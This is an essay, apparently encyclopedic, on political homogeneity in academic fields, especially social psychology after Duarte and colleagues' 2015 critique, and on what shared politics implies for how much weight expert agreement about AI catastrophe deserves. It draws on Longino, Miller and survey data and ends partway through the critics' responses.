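# Political Uniformity in Science and the Political Leanings Behind Views of AI Risk

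## What political uniformity in science is and why it could matter for AI risk

Political homogeneity means that nearly all members of a community share one broad political outlook. Several academic fields are politically homogeneous, most of them left-leaning, and scholars have argued for decades over whether this distorts the fields' findings. José Duarte and colleagues sharpened the dispute in 2015 with a critique of social psychology. A similar worry now applies to the debate about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster caused by advanced AI. The concern camp holds that such a catastrophe is likely enough to need action now, while the dismissal camp holds that it is not.

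Most people who want a view on AI risk cannot check the arguments themselves, because they depend on how AI systems learn, how fast they improve and what a system more capable than its makers would do. So a sensible outsider looks at who agrees with whom. As the philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, anyone able to weigh the evidence directly would not need to ask which experts to trust, and even scientists lack the time to review everything their own field relies on. But the outsider may then notice that the people who agree about AI also vote alike and distrust the same institutions, which raises the question of whether their agreement still counts for as much.

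This involves two questions: whether political homogeneity makes a group's agreement less trustworthy, and whether the camps in the AI debate are politically homogeneous. The second question is factual, and a reader who skips it may correct for a bias that doesn't exist.

Miller also describes what he calls hard cases, in which outsiders struggle to tell whether experts know what they claim to know. In these cases, political camps disagree about the claim, companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from it, and the predictions concern long-term trends rather than events with specific dates. He has climate change and vaccines in mind, but AI catastrophe has all of these features too.

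### Why agreement is evidence at all

Suppose a car hits a fence at night and drives off, and a witness says it was green. In that light, she calls green cars green 80 percent of the time and other cars green 20 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, so her report has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A listener who started at even odds should now be 80 percent confident that the car was green.

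A second witness with the same record watched from another corner and also says the car was green. His mistakes are independent of hers, so the chance that both say green is 0.64 if the car was green and 0.04 if it was not. The ratio is now 16, and the listener's confidence should be about 94 percent.

If the second witness instead saw nothing and repeats whatever the first one told him, he would have said green whether or not she was right. His report then has a ratio of 1, and the total stays at 4.

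A second witness can also add no evidence for a less obvious reason. Suppose both witnesses see the car and never speak to each other, but they look through the same tinted window, so whenever the tint fools one it fools the other. The chance that both say green is then 0.8 if the car was green and 0.2 if it was not. The ratio is again 4, so two honest people who each looked for themselves provide only as much evidence as one.

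Evidential independence is the degree to which people's judgments would not go wrong together for the same reason. Two people judging colors through the same tinted window have none, while most real groups have some. Shared politics might distort a group's judgments as the tint does, but it might also be irrelevant, because an outlook with no bearing on a question does not make people wrong about it together. Working out how much to discount a group's agreement for its shared politics requires a fuller calculation, with estimates of how strongly the outlook biases each judgment.

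The philosopher Alvin Goldman applied the same idea to experts. As Miller explains in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Goldman held that one expert's agreement with another adds evidence only to the extent that the agreement is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If a thousand followers blindly repeat a guru, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Miller accepts the intuition but thinks Goldman's version, which asks how independently each person formed the belief, is too strict for ordinary science. Researchers influence one another all the time, and criticism within a group often improves its conclusions. Large groups also divide up the work, so members have to rely on results they did not check.

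### Longino on assumptions that nobody notices

The philosopher Helen Longino explains how a political outlook could influence scientific judgment, even among researchers who don't want to mislead anyone. Her explanation is subtler than the idea that people believe what suits them.

Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that data never support a theory on their own. For instance, the data may be correlations while the theory is about a cause. Background assumptions are needed to connect the two, and with different assumptions the same data can support different theories. Some of those assumptions carry social or political values. Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, illustrates this with a 1970s controversy over human evolution, in which one account gave the central role to man the hunter and a rival account gave it to woman the gatherer.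 The evidence alone did not establish either account, and each side assumed that the behaviour of one sex had driven the evolution of the whole species.

Researchers are unlikely to discuss an assumption that everyone in their field shares, because nobody thinks to deny it. People spot the influence of values more easily when the values are not their own. Schroeder's *Diversifying science* collects cases in which newcomers noticed this influence, including two where it had led to factual errors. Women in anthropology pointed out that colleagues sorting ancient skeletons by sex had assumed the sturdier ones were male. Feminist scientists showed that stereotypes of courtship had shaped models of fertilisation and led biologists to overlook or misdescribe what happens.

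Longino's remedy is criticism from several points of view, under four conditions. A community needs public forums for criticism, beliefs that change in response to that criticism, and public standards that critics can appeal to. It also needs equality of intellectual authority, so that consensus comes from a dialogue among all relevant perspectives rather than from power or exclusion. The aim is to keep any set of assumptions from prevailing through what Longino calls its "commonality or invisibility".

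A politically homogeneous field could have excellent journals and open-minded members and still fall short, because the people who would have objected are absent. The danger looks greater for AI catastrophe than for most scientific questions. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so judgments about the risk depend heavily on assumptions about whether companies in a race will cut corners, whether governments can regulate a technology they barely understand, and whether markets correct dangerous mistakes in time. People on the left, people on the right, and libertarians tend to make different assumptions, which influence both concern about AI risk and dismissal of it.

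According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Goldman objected that a circle of creationists with their own peer-reviewed journal would meet Longino's conditions if these are read loosely, while biologists who ignore creationists would fail them if they are read strictly. Daniel Hicks worried that sexists and racists could use her demand for equality to claim attention and resources for their theories. According to Rolin, he would therefore require participants to accept that all members have equal standing and that reasonable people can disagree. That rule excludes some political views but does not seem to exclude ordinary conservatives, socialists or libertarians, so it does not resolve the worry about one-sided fields.

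Politics can also influence science openly. Miller endorses the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that values legitimately help decide how much evidence is enough, because they determine which mistakes would be worse. In her example, four studies used the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to the chemical dioxin, but classified some of them differently. Douglas thinks values should not affect how the clear slides are classified. For the borderline ones, she thinks a society that mainly fears cancer should lean towards calling the tissue diseased, and one that mainly fears excessive regulation should lean towards calling it healthy.

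Both concern and dismissal depend on a threshold, because the dispute is over whether catastrophe is likely *enough* to need action. Two people could both put the chance at 2 percent and still disagree about acting, because one of them worries more about premature regulation. When people of similar politics agree that it is time to act, or that it is not, this may be partly because they share a view of whether it is worse to act too soon or too late. That view is a legitimate one to share, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

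### Miller's test for a consensus

Longino describes how a community should conduct its arguments, but an outsider usually sees only the resulting agreement. Miller's account suits an outsider better because he asks what best explains that agreement. He calls a consensus knowledge-based if the best explanation is that its members have found the truth, rather than that they share an interest or value, or face the same pressure.

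Experts may agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. They may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. They may stage a consensus, as leading American geneticists did in 1956 when they hid serious disagreements about safe doses of radiation behind a joint report, partly for fear that physicists would otherwise take over the subject. Political homogeneity mainly suggests a third explanation, that experts share a bias they have little chance of noticing.

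Miller thinks that knowledge beats these rivals when a consensus meets three conditions together, each of them a matter of degree:

- **Shared standards.** The members mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same rules of evidence, so that they really do agree on something.
- **Converging lines of evidence.** Different methods appear to point to the same answer, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing results that do not fit.
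- **Social diversity.** People of different backgrounds and interests accept the conclusion. In the later book Miller's examples include men and women, public and private researchers, and liberals and conservatives.

Diversity among researchers can matter even when the evidence converges. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study with no visible flaws. Then it emerges that tobacco companies helped pay for all of them. The studies themselves haven't changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the consensus. A shared ideology is a weaker influence than a shared funder, or at least a less obvious one, but it could make results converge in the same way, by affecting which questions researchers ask and which findings they double-check.

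Jacob Stegenga denies that social diversity is strictly necessary. He thinks a community must take in all the evidence and judge it on several criteria by rigorous methods. Diversity tends to help with some of this, but too much makes judgments harder to discipline. Miller contrasts this view with his own. They disagree partly about how far to trust the methods. Stegenga's position is attractive where the methods leave little room for interpretation, but forecasts about AI catastrophe leave a lot.

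Diversity is not enough by itself either. The historian and philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed that knowledge best explains a consensus when the group is large, nobody has coerced it, and no subgroup shares some outside trait, such as an ideology, that could account for its agreement. Miller counters with the thirty-year consensus that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. Bacteria were the actual cause, but an influential 1954 paper seemed to have refuted that idea, accepted physiology made it implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These unrelated influences happened to favor the same false conclusion. Tucker could reply that such coincidences become very unlikely as the number of biases grows. Miller answers that this is true only of unanimity. If each of 100 people has a 95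 percent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6 percent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 percent. A politically mixed group can therefore agree on a falsehood, with each side accepting it for different reasons.

A consensus that fails Miller's test may still be correct, and its members' reasons may still be good. Failing the test means only that their agreement adds no further evidence. This is a problem for outsiders who cannot judge the reasons, because they were relying mostly on the agreement.

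### Where political diversity belongs

Rolin distinguishes cognitive diversity from social diversity. A group is cognitively diverse when its members differ in research style, skills, perspective on the subject or access to evidence. It is socially diverse when they differ in moral and political values, or in social position, such as gender, ethnicity or nationality. Political diversity, the presence of members with substantially different political outlooks, is therefore a form of social diversity. In a later article, *Social and cognitive diversity in science*, Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues (2023) subdivide social diversity, separating differences in social and political values from demographic ones.

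The finer division is useful because a laboratory's members can come from twenty countries and still all vote the same way. Schroeder makes a similar point about gender, noting that some men see things in a feminist way and not all women do. Checklists for a trustworthy community can blur this distinction. The historian Naomi Oreskes's checklist, which Miller reproduces, names age, gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality and country of origin, but includes politics only under "personal values".

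Social diversity improves research mostly by bringing cognitive diversity, or differences in thinking, but Rolin stresses that it does not do this automatically. A conservative and a socialist who trained in the same department may make identical assumptions about neural networks. Rolin and colleagues also mention the risks that subgroups will harden into opposing camps and that interest groups will use visible disagreement to manufacture doubt. A count of left- and right-leaning researchers can therefore show whether one likely source of criticism is missing, but it cannot show by itself how well a community examines its assumptions.

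### How to measure a political leaning

Measuring scientists' political leanings is difficult. The simplest method is a survey that asks them to place themselves on a scale, often of seven points, from very liberal to very conservative. Surveys can cover people in any country, with any party affiliation or none. But some people will not answer, and those in an unpopular minority may be the most reluctant. People also judge themselves against those around them, so a "moderate" in a left-leaning department may be well to the left of the country as a whole. The labels vary in meaning between countries too, and in much of Europe "liberal" suggests support for free markets.

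Party registration records include people who ignore surveys. Around thirty American states record a party when a citizen registers to vote, and researchers can match those records to staff lists. This method omits foreign citizens and residents of the other states, and it doesn't reveal what unaffiliated voters think. Some people also register with the locally dominant party so they can vote in the more important primary.

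Donations show more commitment. The US Federal Election Commission publishes the name and employer of anyone who gives a federal candidate more than 200 dollars in an election cycle, which makes it easy to compare companies. Most people don't donate, though, and those who do are unusually partisan. If 20 of a laboratory's 200 employees donate and 19 of them give to Democrats, then 95 percent of the donors favour one party, but the politics of the other 180 employees remain unknown. Foreign citizens without permanent residence cannot legally donate, which leaves a serious gap in the data because AI recruits so internationally.

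All these measures have trouble with views that do not fit on a single left–right scale. A libertarian, who wants the state to keep out of both markets and private life, might tick "moderate", "conservative" or nothing. A progressive who thinks technology companies have far too much power may donate to the same candidate as a Democrat who admires those companies. For AI, such differences could matter more than party, since views on whether the state should restrain private firms bear directly on how to handle the technology. Registered Democrats may disagree deeply about that, while a group split evenly between the parties may be almost entirely libertarian.

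## The case that political uniformity damages research

Psychologists have surveyed their profession's politics since at least the 1960s, and some believe those politics have damaged its research. In 1994 Philip Tetlock, later known for his work on forecasting, asked whether psychologists were "ideologues masquerading as scientists" and argued that moral and political values had led them to unjustified conclusions about nuclear deterrence and prejudice. In 2001 Richard Redding argued that the lack of political diversity also threatened the validity of findings in psychology's other branches.

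Tetlock returned to the subject in 2015 with Duarte, Crawford and three other co-authors in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*. They argue that academic psychology once had considerable political diversity but lost nearly all of it in fifty years, and that this loss can make findings less valid. They claim that more diversity would improve the science by weakening shared biases and giving the majority some competent opposition. They attribute the shortage of non-liberals to a combination of self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination. None of the six identifies as a conservative or a Republican. They describe themselves as one liberal, one centrist, two libertarians, one person who fits no category and one contrarian who prefers not to be asked about politics.

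"Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science" makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. It argues that political uniformity does not harm specific studies in many, perhaps most, areas of social psychology. It expects problems in research on subjects that matter to the left, such as race, gender, inequality and the environment, and in research on conservatives themselves. Even there, it does not claim that most studies are wrong. It warns that the field as a whole may fail to reach the truth because hardly anyone in it would think to ask the question differently. This applies Longino's point about unnoticed assumptions to left and right.

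### How far psychology moved left

Duarte and colleagues take their data for 1924 to 1960 from a 1965 publication by McClintock and colleagues. Psychology professors reported voting Republican about as often as Democratic in the presidential elections of the 1920s. From the 1930s they favoured Democrats, although substantial minorities voted for Willkie, Eisenhower and Nixon. Many of these figures are based on people's memories of how they voted, sometimes decades earlier. Party was also a weaker guide to ideology then, since there were many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats.

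The recent figures come from two faculty surveys, one that Rothman and colleagues report for 1999 and one by Gross and Simmons for 2006. By 2006, Democrats outnumbered Republicans among psychology professors by more than 11 to 1. 84 percent of psychologists called themselves liberal and 8 percent conservative, while among Americans overall, conservatives outnumbered liberals by about two to one.

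One of the co-authors, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2015), dates the change more precisely in *It's finally out*. He puts the ratio at 4 to 1 or less before the 1990s and about 12 to 1 some twenty years later, and he attributes the jump to baby boomers replacing the generation before them. But the sources listed for the chart he relies on cover only 1924 to 1960, 1999, 2006 and 2012. They are good evidence that psychology moved a long way left, but the gap between 1960 and 1999 makes it hard to tell when, so his explanation has little support.

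The most quoted number for social psychology is also the weakest. At a conference in 2011, Haidt asked an audience of roughly 1,000 to indicate their politics by raising their hands. He counted 3 conservatives, 12 libertarians and 20 moderates, and estimated that 80 percent were liberals, or about 267 liberals for every conservative. Duarte and colleagues call this ratio "surely an overestimate", because some conservatives would not have wanted to identify themselves in front of their colleagues.

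In 2012, Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers ran an anonymous survey about politics, emailing everyone on the discussion list of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the field's main professional body. Of the 292 people who took part, 85 percent called themselves liberal, 9 percent moderate and 6 percent conservative, or about 14 liberals for every conservative. Ten percent of faculty were conservative, compared with 2 percent of graduate students and postdocs. People chose whether to answer, so the sample may not represent the field, and those annoyed by its politics had more reason than most to reply. According to Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, a later report by the society gave a similar figure, with conservatives making up 4 percent of members.

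Inbar and Lammers also ran an earlier survey, with 508 responses, that asked about separate issues instead of an overall label. Only 3.9 percent of respondents were conservative on social issues, but 10.3 percent were on foreign policy and 17.9 percent on economics. Duarte and colleagues set these results aside because they think willingness to call oneself a conservative is the best measure of political diversity. That is debatable. The economic figure seems more relevant to whether any social psychologists would doubt the case for regulating an industry, and it suggests that nearly one in five might.

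Political balance varies widely by field. Surveys from 2006 and 2007 found that 58 to 66 percent of American social scientists were liberal and 5 to 8 percent were conservative, with similar figures in the humanities. In business, engineering and computer science, the two groups were about equal in size. The surveys are old and include community colleges, so they are weak evidence about today's AI laboratories, but they are a reason not to assume that computer scientists vote like psychologists.

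### Values inside the measures

A lopsided field could still produce sound results, so Duarte and colleagues need to explain how politics affects the findings. They begin with a story that the sociologist Christian Smith thinks his discipline shares. In this story, most people once lived in oppressive traditional societies, a long struggle produced modern liberal welfare states, and the remaining task is to dismantle the inequality that persists. Duarte and colleagues think many social psychologists accept this story too. A field united by such a story can become a "cohesive moral community", in which members avoid or never think of hypotheses that would undermine the story.

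One result of political uniformity is that researchers treat a political value as a fact and score disagreement with it as an error. The main example is a 2010 study by Feygina and colleagues of why people deny "environmental realities". It drew on system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair. The study measured four kinds of denial by asking people whether they agreed with statements.

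| Supposed denial of | Example of an answer that counts as denial | Duarte and colleagues' objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The possibility of an ecological crisis | Disagreeing that on present trends "we will soon experience a major environmental catastrophe" | A person can doubt this and still think a crisis possible. "Soon" and "major" have no definition. |
| Limits to growth | Agreeing that the Earth has "plenty of natural resources" if people learn to develop them | Plenty does not mean unlimited, and scholars dispute how scarce resources are. |
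| The need to live within nature's constraints | Agreeing that humans will eventually know enough about nature to control it | This is a prophecy about the future, so there is no fact yet to deny. |
| The danger of disrupting nature's balance | Agreeing that nature can cope with the effects of modern industry | This is another vague prediction, and "balance" has no definition either. |

An engineer who accepts every published measurement of rising temperatures and sea levels, but expects technology to deal with the consequences, could score as a denier on all four items. The scale cannot distinguish her from someone who thinks the measurements are wrong. Earlier researchers had said such items measured "attitudes" or "primitive beliefs", and the 2010 study was the first to call this "denial". To test for real denial, Duarte and colleagues suggest showing people a time-lapse video of the sea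 rising over an island and asking whether the water level went up.

Feygina and colleagues then related the scores to system justification. The correlation may be sound, but it shows only that people who think society is fair hold fewer environmentalist beliefs, which doesn't imply that anything is wrong with them. Because the scores are mislabeled, the study appears to explain why defenders of the existing order refuse to face facts, which would be a more interesting result. Collecting more data with the same scale wouldn't reveal the mislabeling.

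A survey about AI could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose researchers asked people whether advanced AI would soon cause a catastrophe and scored every "no" as denial of the risk. Someone who put the chance at 10 percent and wanted strict regulation would probably answer "no" and be counted as a denier. Researchers with the opposite sympathies could score every "yes" as fear of technology, which would be no more justified.

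Duarte and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Son Hing and colleagues, which reported that people with certain right-wing traits made more unethical decisions. The decisions counted as unethical included declining to formally take a female colleague's side in a sexual harassment complaint, when participants had little information about the case, and putting a company's welfare ahead of unspecified harm to the environment. Many people would disapprove of both, but the study built that disapproval into its definition of ethics.

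Tetlock's remedy for such cases is the turnabout test, in which a researcher imagines the same study with the politics reversed. A conservative field might publish papers on "the denial of the benefits of church attendance", or call liberals unethical because they show less respect for authority and private property. A researcher who would find those papers absurd has reason to question the originals too.

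### Topics that nobody studies and people whom the field misdescribes

Shared politics can also influence which questions researchers ask. Duarte and colleagues say that social psychologists had called stereotypes inaccurate since the 1930s without evidence. Some stereotypes are too crude to test, but others are estimates that researchers can check against data, such as the share of a group that finishes high school. Clark McCauley, one of the very few openly conservative social psychologists, began testing such estimates rigorously with a colleague in 1978. Dozens of later studies found considerable accuracy, and Duarte and colleagues call stereotype accuracy one of the most robust effects in the field.

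The review they cite for that conclusion is by Lee Jussim, who is one of the six and has a long-standing position in the dispute, though that does not make the review wrong. The history of the question is also only one case, in which a conservative asked something his colleagues had neglected. It can't establish how often this happens or how long a liberal would have taken to ask.

Research on prejudice is a second example. For decades psychologists mostly studied prejudice against groups that were low in status or left-leaning, such as African Americans and communists, and concluded that prejudice was mainly found on the right. When researchers added groups such as religious Christians, they found that liberals were prejudiced too, against people they associated with the right. John Chambers, who led some of this work, is a libertarian, and Duarte and colleagues think his politics contributed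 to his choice of groups. They also point out that Duarte's coauthor Jarret Crawford, who has published similar research, is to their knowledge a liberal. Researchers can therefore question a field's conclusions even if they share its politics, but Duarte and colleagues think a field with more non-liberals would correct its mistakes sooner.

The last source of error they describe is how the field characterises liberals and conservatives. The psychologist Bob Altemeyer had found that people who scored high on his scale of right-wing authoritarianism favoured mandatory Christian prayer in American schools over mandatory Muslim prayer in Arab ones, whereas low scorers opposed both. He concluded that the high scorers were hypocritical and the low scorers fair-minded.

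Crawford suspected that the low scorers looked consistent only because they objected to all mandatory prayer, which would hide any bias between religions. In 2012 he repeated the comparison with voluntary prayer, which both groups could accept. High scorers still preferred Christian prayer, but low scorers now preferred Muslim prayer. In another of his studies, participants decided how to punish a general for criticising the president. Low scorers punished a critic of Barack Obama more harshly than a critic of George W. Bush, while high scorers, who disapproved of any criticism of authority, treated the two alike.

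These experiments are stronger evidence than the stereotypes example because Crawford changed the feature he thought had produced the original result, and the result changed. The existing literature had described one side as rigid partly because of the situations it happened to test. Crawford's experiments found bias on both sides.

### Why more diversity might help

The third claim is that diversity would improve the science. The main argument for it is that people are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to play down the rest. Intelligence does not protect against this, since people with higher IQs think of more reasons for their own side but no more for the other. Training in critical thinking suppresses the bias only temporarily. But people are much better at finding faults in the reasoning of those who disagree with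 them.

Duarte and colleagues want fields to include researchers with different biases, since nobody can eliminate bias. A conservative psychologist is biased too, but in a different direction, so she and her liberal colleagues are less likely to make the same mistakes. In a politically uniform field, reviewers work hard to find flaws in papers with unwelcome conclusions but let welcome ones through, so some claims become accepted wisdom without close examination. A dissenting minority would force the majority to think harder, and a majority view that survived the challenge would deserve more confidence.

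The direct evidence that political diversity has this effect is thin. Duarte and colleagues cite a 1965 experiment in which pairs of one liberal and one conservative found more creative solutions than pairs who shared their politics, to problems such as how a person of average talent could become famous. Research in organisations also suggests that differences in viewpoint help with open-ended exploration, but in that research "viewpoint" includes expertise and much else. In the body of the article, Duarte and colleagues write that there are "grounds for hypothesizing" that political diversity would improve the field, which describes their evidence more fairly than the title does.

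### Why there are so few conservatives

Duarte and colleagues reject the idea that conservatives are too unintelligent for academic work. Social conservatives tend to score somewhat lower on tests of ability, but economic conservatives tend to score higher. Duarte and colleagues also find little evidence that education itself makes students liberal. Students tend to move towards the politics of the people around them, whether liberal or conservative.

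Duarte and colleagues accept that liberals are more interested in a research career. Liberals score higher on openness to experience, a personality trait that draws people to research, and they start college more interested in getting a doctorate. Once a field leans left, it attracts more liberals, who expect to fit in. Haidt calls self-selection "a big part of the explanation" and says the field would lean left even without discrimination. The sociologist Neil Gross thinks self-selection is the main cause. If it were the only cause, Duarte and colleagues say, the moral case for intervening would be weaker, but diversity would improve the research just as much.

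They believe, however, that hostility keeps some people out. After his 2011 talk, Haidt received emails from conservatives who hid their politics or had left the field. One former graduate student described a professor who, each time a soldier's death in Iraq made the headlines, wrote to blame the student for not having supported John Kerry. Inbar and Lammers surveyed people on whether they found their own field hostile to their political views. Counting any answer from "somewhat" upwards as a yes, they found that 14 of 17 conservatives (82 percent), 18 of 25 moderates (72 percent) and 18 of 266 liberals (7 percent) did. Those groups add up to 308 people, but only 292 took the survey, so at least one of the counts that Duarte and colleagues print must be slightly off. The gap between conservatives and liberals is far too wide for that to matter, though 17 conservatives is a very small group.

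Inbar and Lammers also asked people whether they would discriminate. In one question, two equally qualified candidates apply for a job, one of them "politically quite conservative", and respondents say how inclined they would be to vote for the more liberal one. They asked similar questions about reviewing and symposium invitations. The liberals answered as follows.

| Decision | Admitted at least a trace of bias | Chose "somewhat" or above |
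| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | 82% | 43% |
| Reviewing a grant | 82% | 27% |
| Reviewing a paper | 78% | 21% |
| Inviting to a symposium | 56% | 15% |

The 82 percent that accounts of the survey often lead with includes people who chose the mildest answer short of "not at all". The right-hand column is better evidence of a real willingness to discriminate, and 43 percent is still a remarkable share to admit to it. On the hiring question, 67 percent of moderates and 83 percent of conservatives said "not at all". That question asked only about favouring the more liberal candidate, so the result doesn't show that conservatives are fairer. The vote was also hypothetical, and Duarte and colleagues rely partly on older field experiments with reviewers to argue that people act this way in practice.

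Later surveys found similar results. In 2017, Honeycutt and Freberg repeated the study and extended it across academic disciplines. They again found academics willing to discriminate against their ideological opponents, and conservative faculty again reported more hostility than others. Peters and colleagues found the same patterns in an international sample of philosophers. In the 2019 report on the membership of Inbar and Lammers's society, half of the conservatives said they had experienced subtle exclusion, compared with 14.2 percent of liberals, 24.9 percent of racial and ethnic minorities, and 20.1 percent of sexual minorities. The conservative group was again small, as Honeycutt and Jussim acknowledge. They add that in recent student surveys, even liberals agreed that conservative and religious classmates faced disproportionate hostility from faculty.

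### How others have extended the argument

Honeycutt and Jussim turned the critique into a model in which bias can affect every stage of research: who becomes a social scientist, what questions they ask, how they measure things, how they interpret results, which results they suppress, which papers they cite and what enters the textbooks. Each stage builds on the one before, so small biases could add up.

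Their best example of biased interpretation involves two effects of about the same size, a correlation of roughly 0.11. Prominent psychologists called an effect that size socially important in research on unconscious racial bias, while another prominent psychologist called it trivially small in research on differences between men and women. Both descriptions support an egalitarian conclusion, and both appeared in highly cited articles without anyone remarking on the contradiction.

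Honeycutt and Jussim cite Zigerell as evidence of suppression. In 2018, Zigerell uncovered 17 unpublished experiments on racial bias, with more than 13,000 respondents in total. The experiments found no bias against black people among white respondents, but some bias in favour of black people among black respondents. Journals rarely publish null results, which could explain why most of these findings went unpublished. Honeycutt and Jussim reply that the result for black respondents was statistically significant and still nobody published it. They concede that no one may ever know how far politics was responsible.

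The evidence on citations is harder to interpret. A 2012 paper with one experiment and 127 participants found that scientific hiring favoured men, and a 2015 paper with five experiments and 873 participants found that it favoured women. Between 2015 and late 2019, other researchers cited the smaller study 1,470 times and the larger one 194 times. Politics may well explain part of that gap. But Honeycutt and Jussim also cite a famous experiment which reported that reminders of old age made people walk more slowly. After a failed replication was published, the original still received over four times as many citations as the replication, although left-wing researchers have no obvious stake in the result. Psychologists seem to neglect failed replications in general, which could produce some of the gaps that Honeycutt and Jussim attribute to politics.

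One of their cases is more encouraging. In 2019, Keith Stanovich and a colleague found that their own scale of open-minded thinking was unfair to religious people, who took questions about changing their "beliefs" to be about faith. They noticed the problem because some correlations were suspiciously strong. So researchers can find a hidden assumption without a dissenter to point it out, although this one went unnoticed for nearly two decades.

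In *Paradigmatic Progressivism* (2025), Jesse Smith argues that such assumptions are a more serious problem than open activism, because sincere researchers inherit them along with their methods. He points to a common authoritarianism scale that includes the item "The old-fashioned ways and values still show the best way to live." Conservatives naturally agree with this more often, so the finding that they are more authoritarian follows almost by definition. He suggests that researchers could as easily have called the trait "orderliness". He acknowledges that claims from such research may still be true.

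In a companion essay, *Toward a Conservative Social Science*, Smith (2025) calls for a separate research tradition alongside the progressive one, whereas Duarte and colleagues want more non-liberals inside the existing field. The new tradition would start from the premises that tradition is valuable and social order is fragile, and would study neglected subjects such as how military service shapes and integrates people. Smith insists that it should not begin with right-wing conclusions or follow the Republican platform, but that will be difficult to guarantee. A tradition that recruits people for their outlook could develop blind spots of its own, and two separate camps may criticise each other less than colleagues in one department would.

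Other writers have extended the argument beyond psychology. Martin (2015), in *How Ideology Has Hindered Sociological Insight, Summarized*, applies it to sociology, and Gray (2019), in *Diagnosis versus Ideological Diversity*, says that political scientists' shared outlook affects which research they consider interesting or relevant. The criminologist Callie Burt's *Ideological Homogeneity and Its Epistemic Discontents* (2026) uses research on transgender issues as a case study. Burt is also a party to that dispute, and answered critics of an earlier article on the Equality Act, an American anti-discrimination bill, in *Discounting Females, Denying Sex, and Disregarding Dangers from Self-ID* (2022). Participants know a literature well and may notice omissions that others miss, but a participant's case study is not a neutral test of whether homogeneity caused those omissions.

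### The remedies

Duarte and colleagues take most of their institutional measures from a 2005 report by the American Psychological Association on race, gender, sexual orientation and disability, and apply them to politics. They suggest that professional societies adopt anti-discrimination policies, survey members about the climate, study the obstacles that non-liberal students face, and keep a list of conservative, moderate and libertarian reviewers. The societies could also offer dissertation awards and travel money to attract such students. Duarte and colleagues do not propose political quotas. Redding supports the parallel between political and other kinds of diversity in *Sociopolitical insularity is psychology's Achilles heel* (2015), saying that the arguments for political diversity are identical to those for demographic and cultural diversity.

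Professors would admit that the field has a problem, invite challenges from students who disagree, and add politics to their departments' diversity statements. Reviewers would apply the turnabout test to any paper on a charged subject, and researchers would acknowledge their mistakes publicly. Honeycutt and Jussim add that researchers should design studies to decide between rival theories, and should wait for long, sceptical scrutiny before basing a public programme on a finding.

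A politically uniform group could adopt several of these habits immediately. Duarte and colleagues also recommend adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance to run it fairly. This may be their most promising proposal, because it lets each side object before the results are in. But as they note, it depends on finding non-liberal social psychologists to collaborate with.

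## The case that it does little damage, or that political diversity is the wrong remedy

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which invites other scholars to comment on its main articles, published Duarte and colleagues' paper with 33 commentaries and a reply from the six authors. Crawford (2015), in *Political diversity in social psychology*, says the authors were very surprised by how supportive most of the commentaries were. Nearly all the commentators accepted that social psychology lacks political diversity, and none denied that this could, in principle, distort its conclusions.

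The commentators agreed that a uniform field can go wrong, but the reply overstates how strongly that supports the authors' case. The commentators disagreed about how often a uniform field does go wrong, and especially about whether recruiting people with other politics would help.

### Whether a field of Democrats leans left

Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen, two psychologists in Germany, deny that a Democratic majority among psychologists shows a leftward bias. They used a database that places parties from more than 50 countries on a left–right scale according to their election programmes. They compared the two American parties with 99 parties from twelve other countries that together publish about as much psychology as the United States. The Democrats were close to the international midpoint, and the Republicans were about one standard deviation to its right. Both American parties had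 also moved right since the 1980s. A psychologist with moderate opinions might once have voted for either party and now be comfortable with only one, so the growing share of Democrats need not mean that psychologists changed their views.

Duarte and colleagues answer that extremism is notoriously hard to compare across countries, that their evidence includes ideology and policy views as well as party, and that the studies they found to be biased are still biased regardless. They say they would change their minds if surveys found that around 20 percent of social psychologists belonged to moderate-right or libertarian parties and held non-left views.

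Hilbig and Moshagen have a good argument against calling the field far left, but it does not reduce the worry about homogeneity, because nearly everyone in a field can be moderate by world standards and still share assumptions that nobody questions.

Michal Bilewicz and colleagues asked 132 social psychologists in four countries about economic and social issues separately. Those in Britain and the United States leaned left on both, while those in Poland and Hungary leaned left on social issues and right on economics. Western social psychologists often study prejudice and climate-change denial, while East European ones study complaining, feelings of entitlement and belief in an unjust world, which they tend to treat as pathologies. Bilewicz and colleagues suggest that psychologists define themselves against the opinions of low-status groups in their own societies.

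Duarte and colleagues reply that even the East Europeans lean left on social issues, which they think are the most likely to distort research. The samples were small, with only 22 people from Britain. But if the pattern is real, it supports the general worry about shared outlooks and undermines the American version, because a field with free-market views also seems to have found a group of people to diagnose.

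### How much damage there is

Alice Eagly thinks the target article misrepresents social psychology. Gordon Allport, a founder of research on stereotypes, wrote in the 1950s that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". Eagly has reviewed evidence that beliefs about men and women match the data fairly well, apparently without angering her colleagues. She adds that hundreds of studies of whether people favour information that suits their attitudes give no reason to think people on the right do so more. Some studies did describe conservatives one-sidedly, but other researchers soon produced contrary evidence. In her view, liberal psychologists follow the same scientific rules as everyone else, and those rules tend to correct bias over time.

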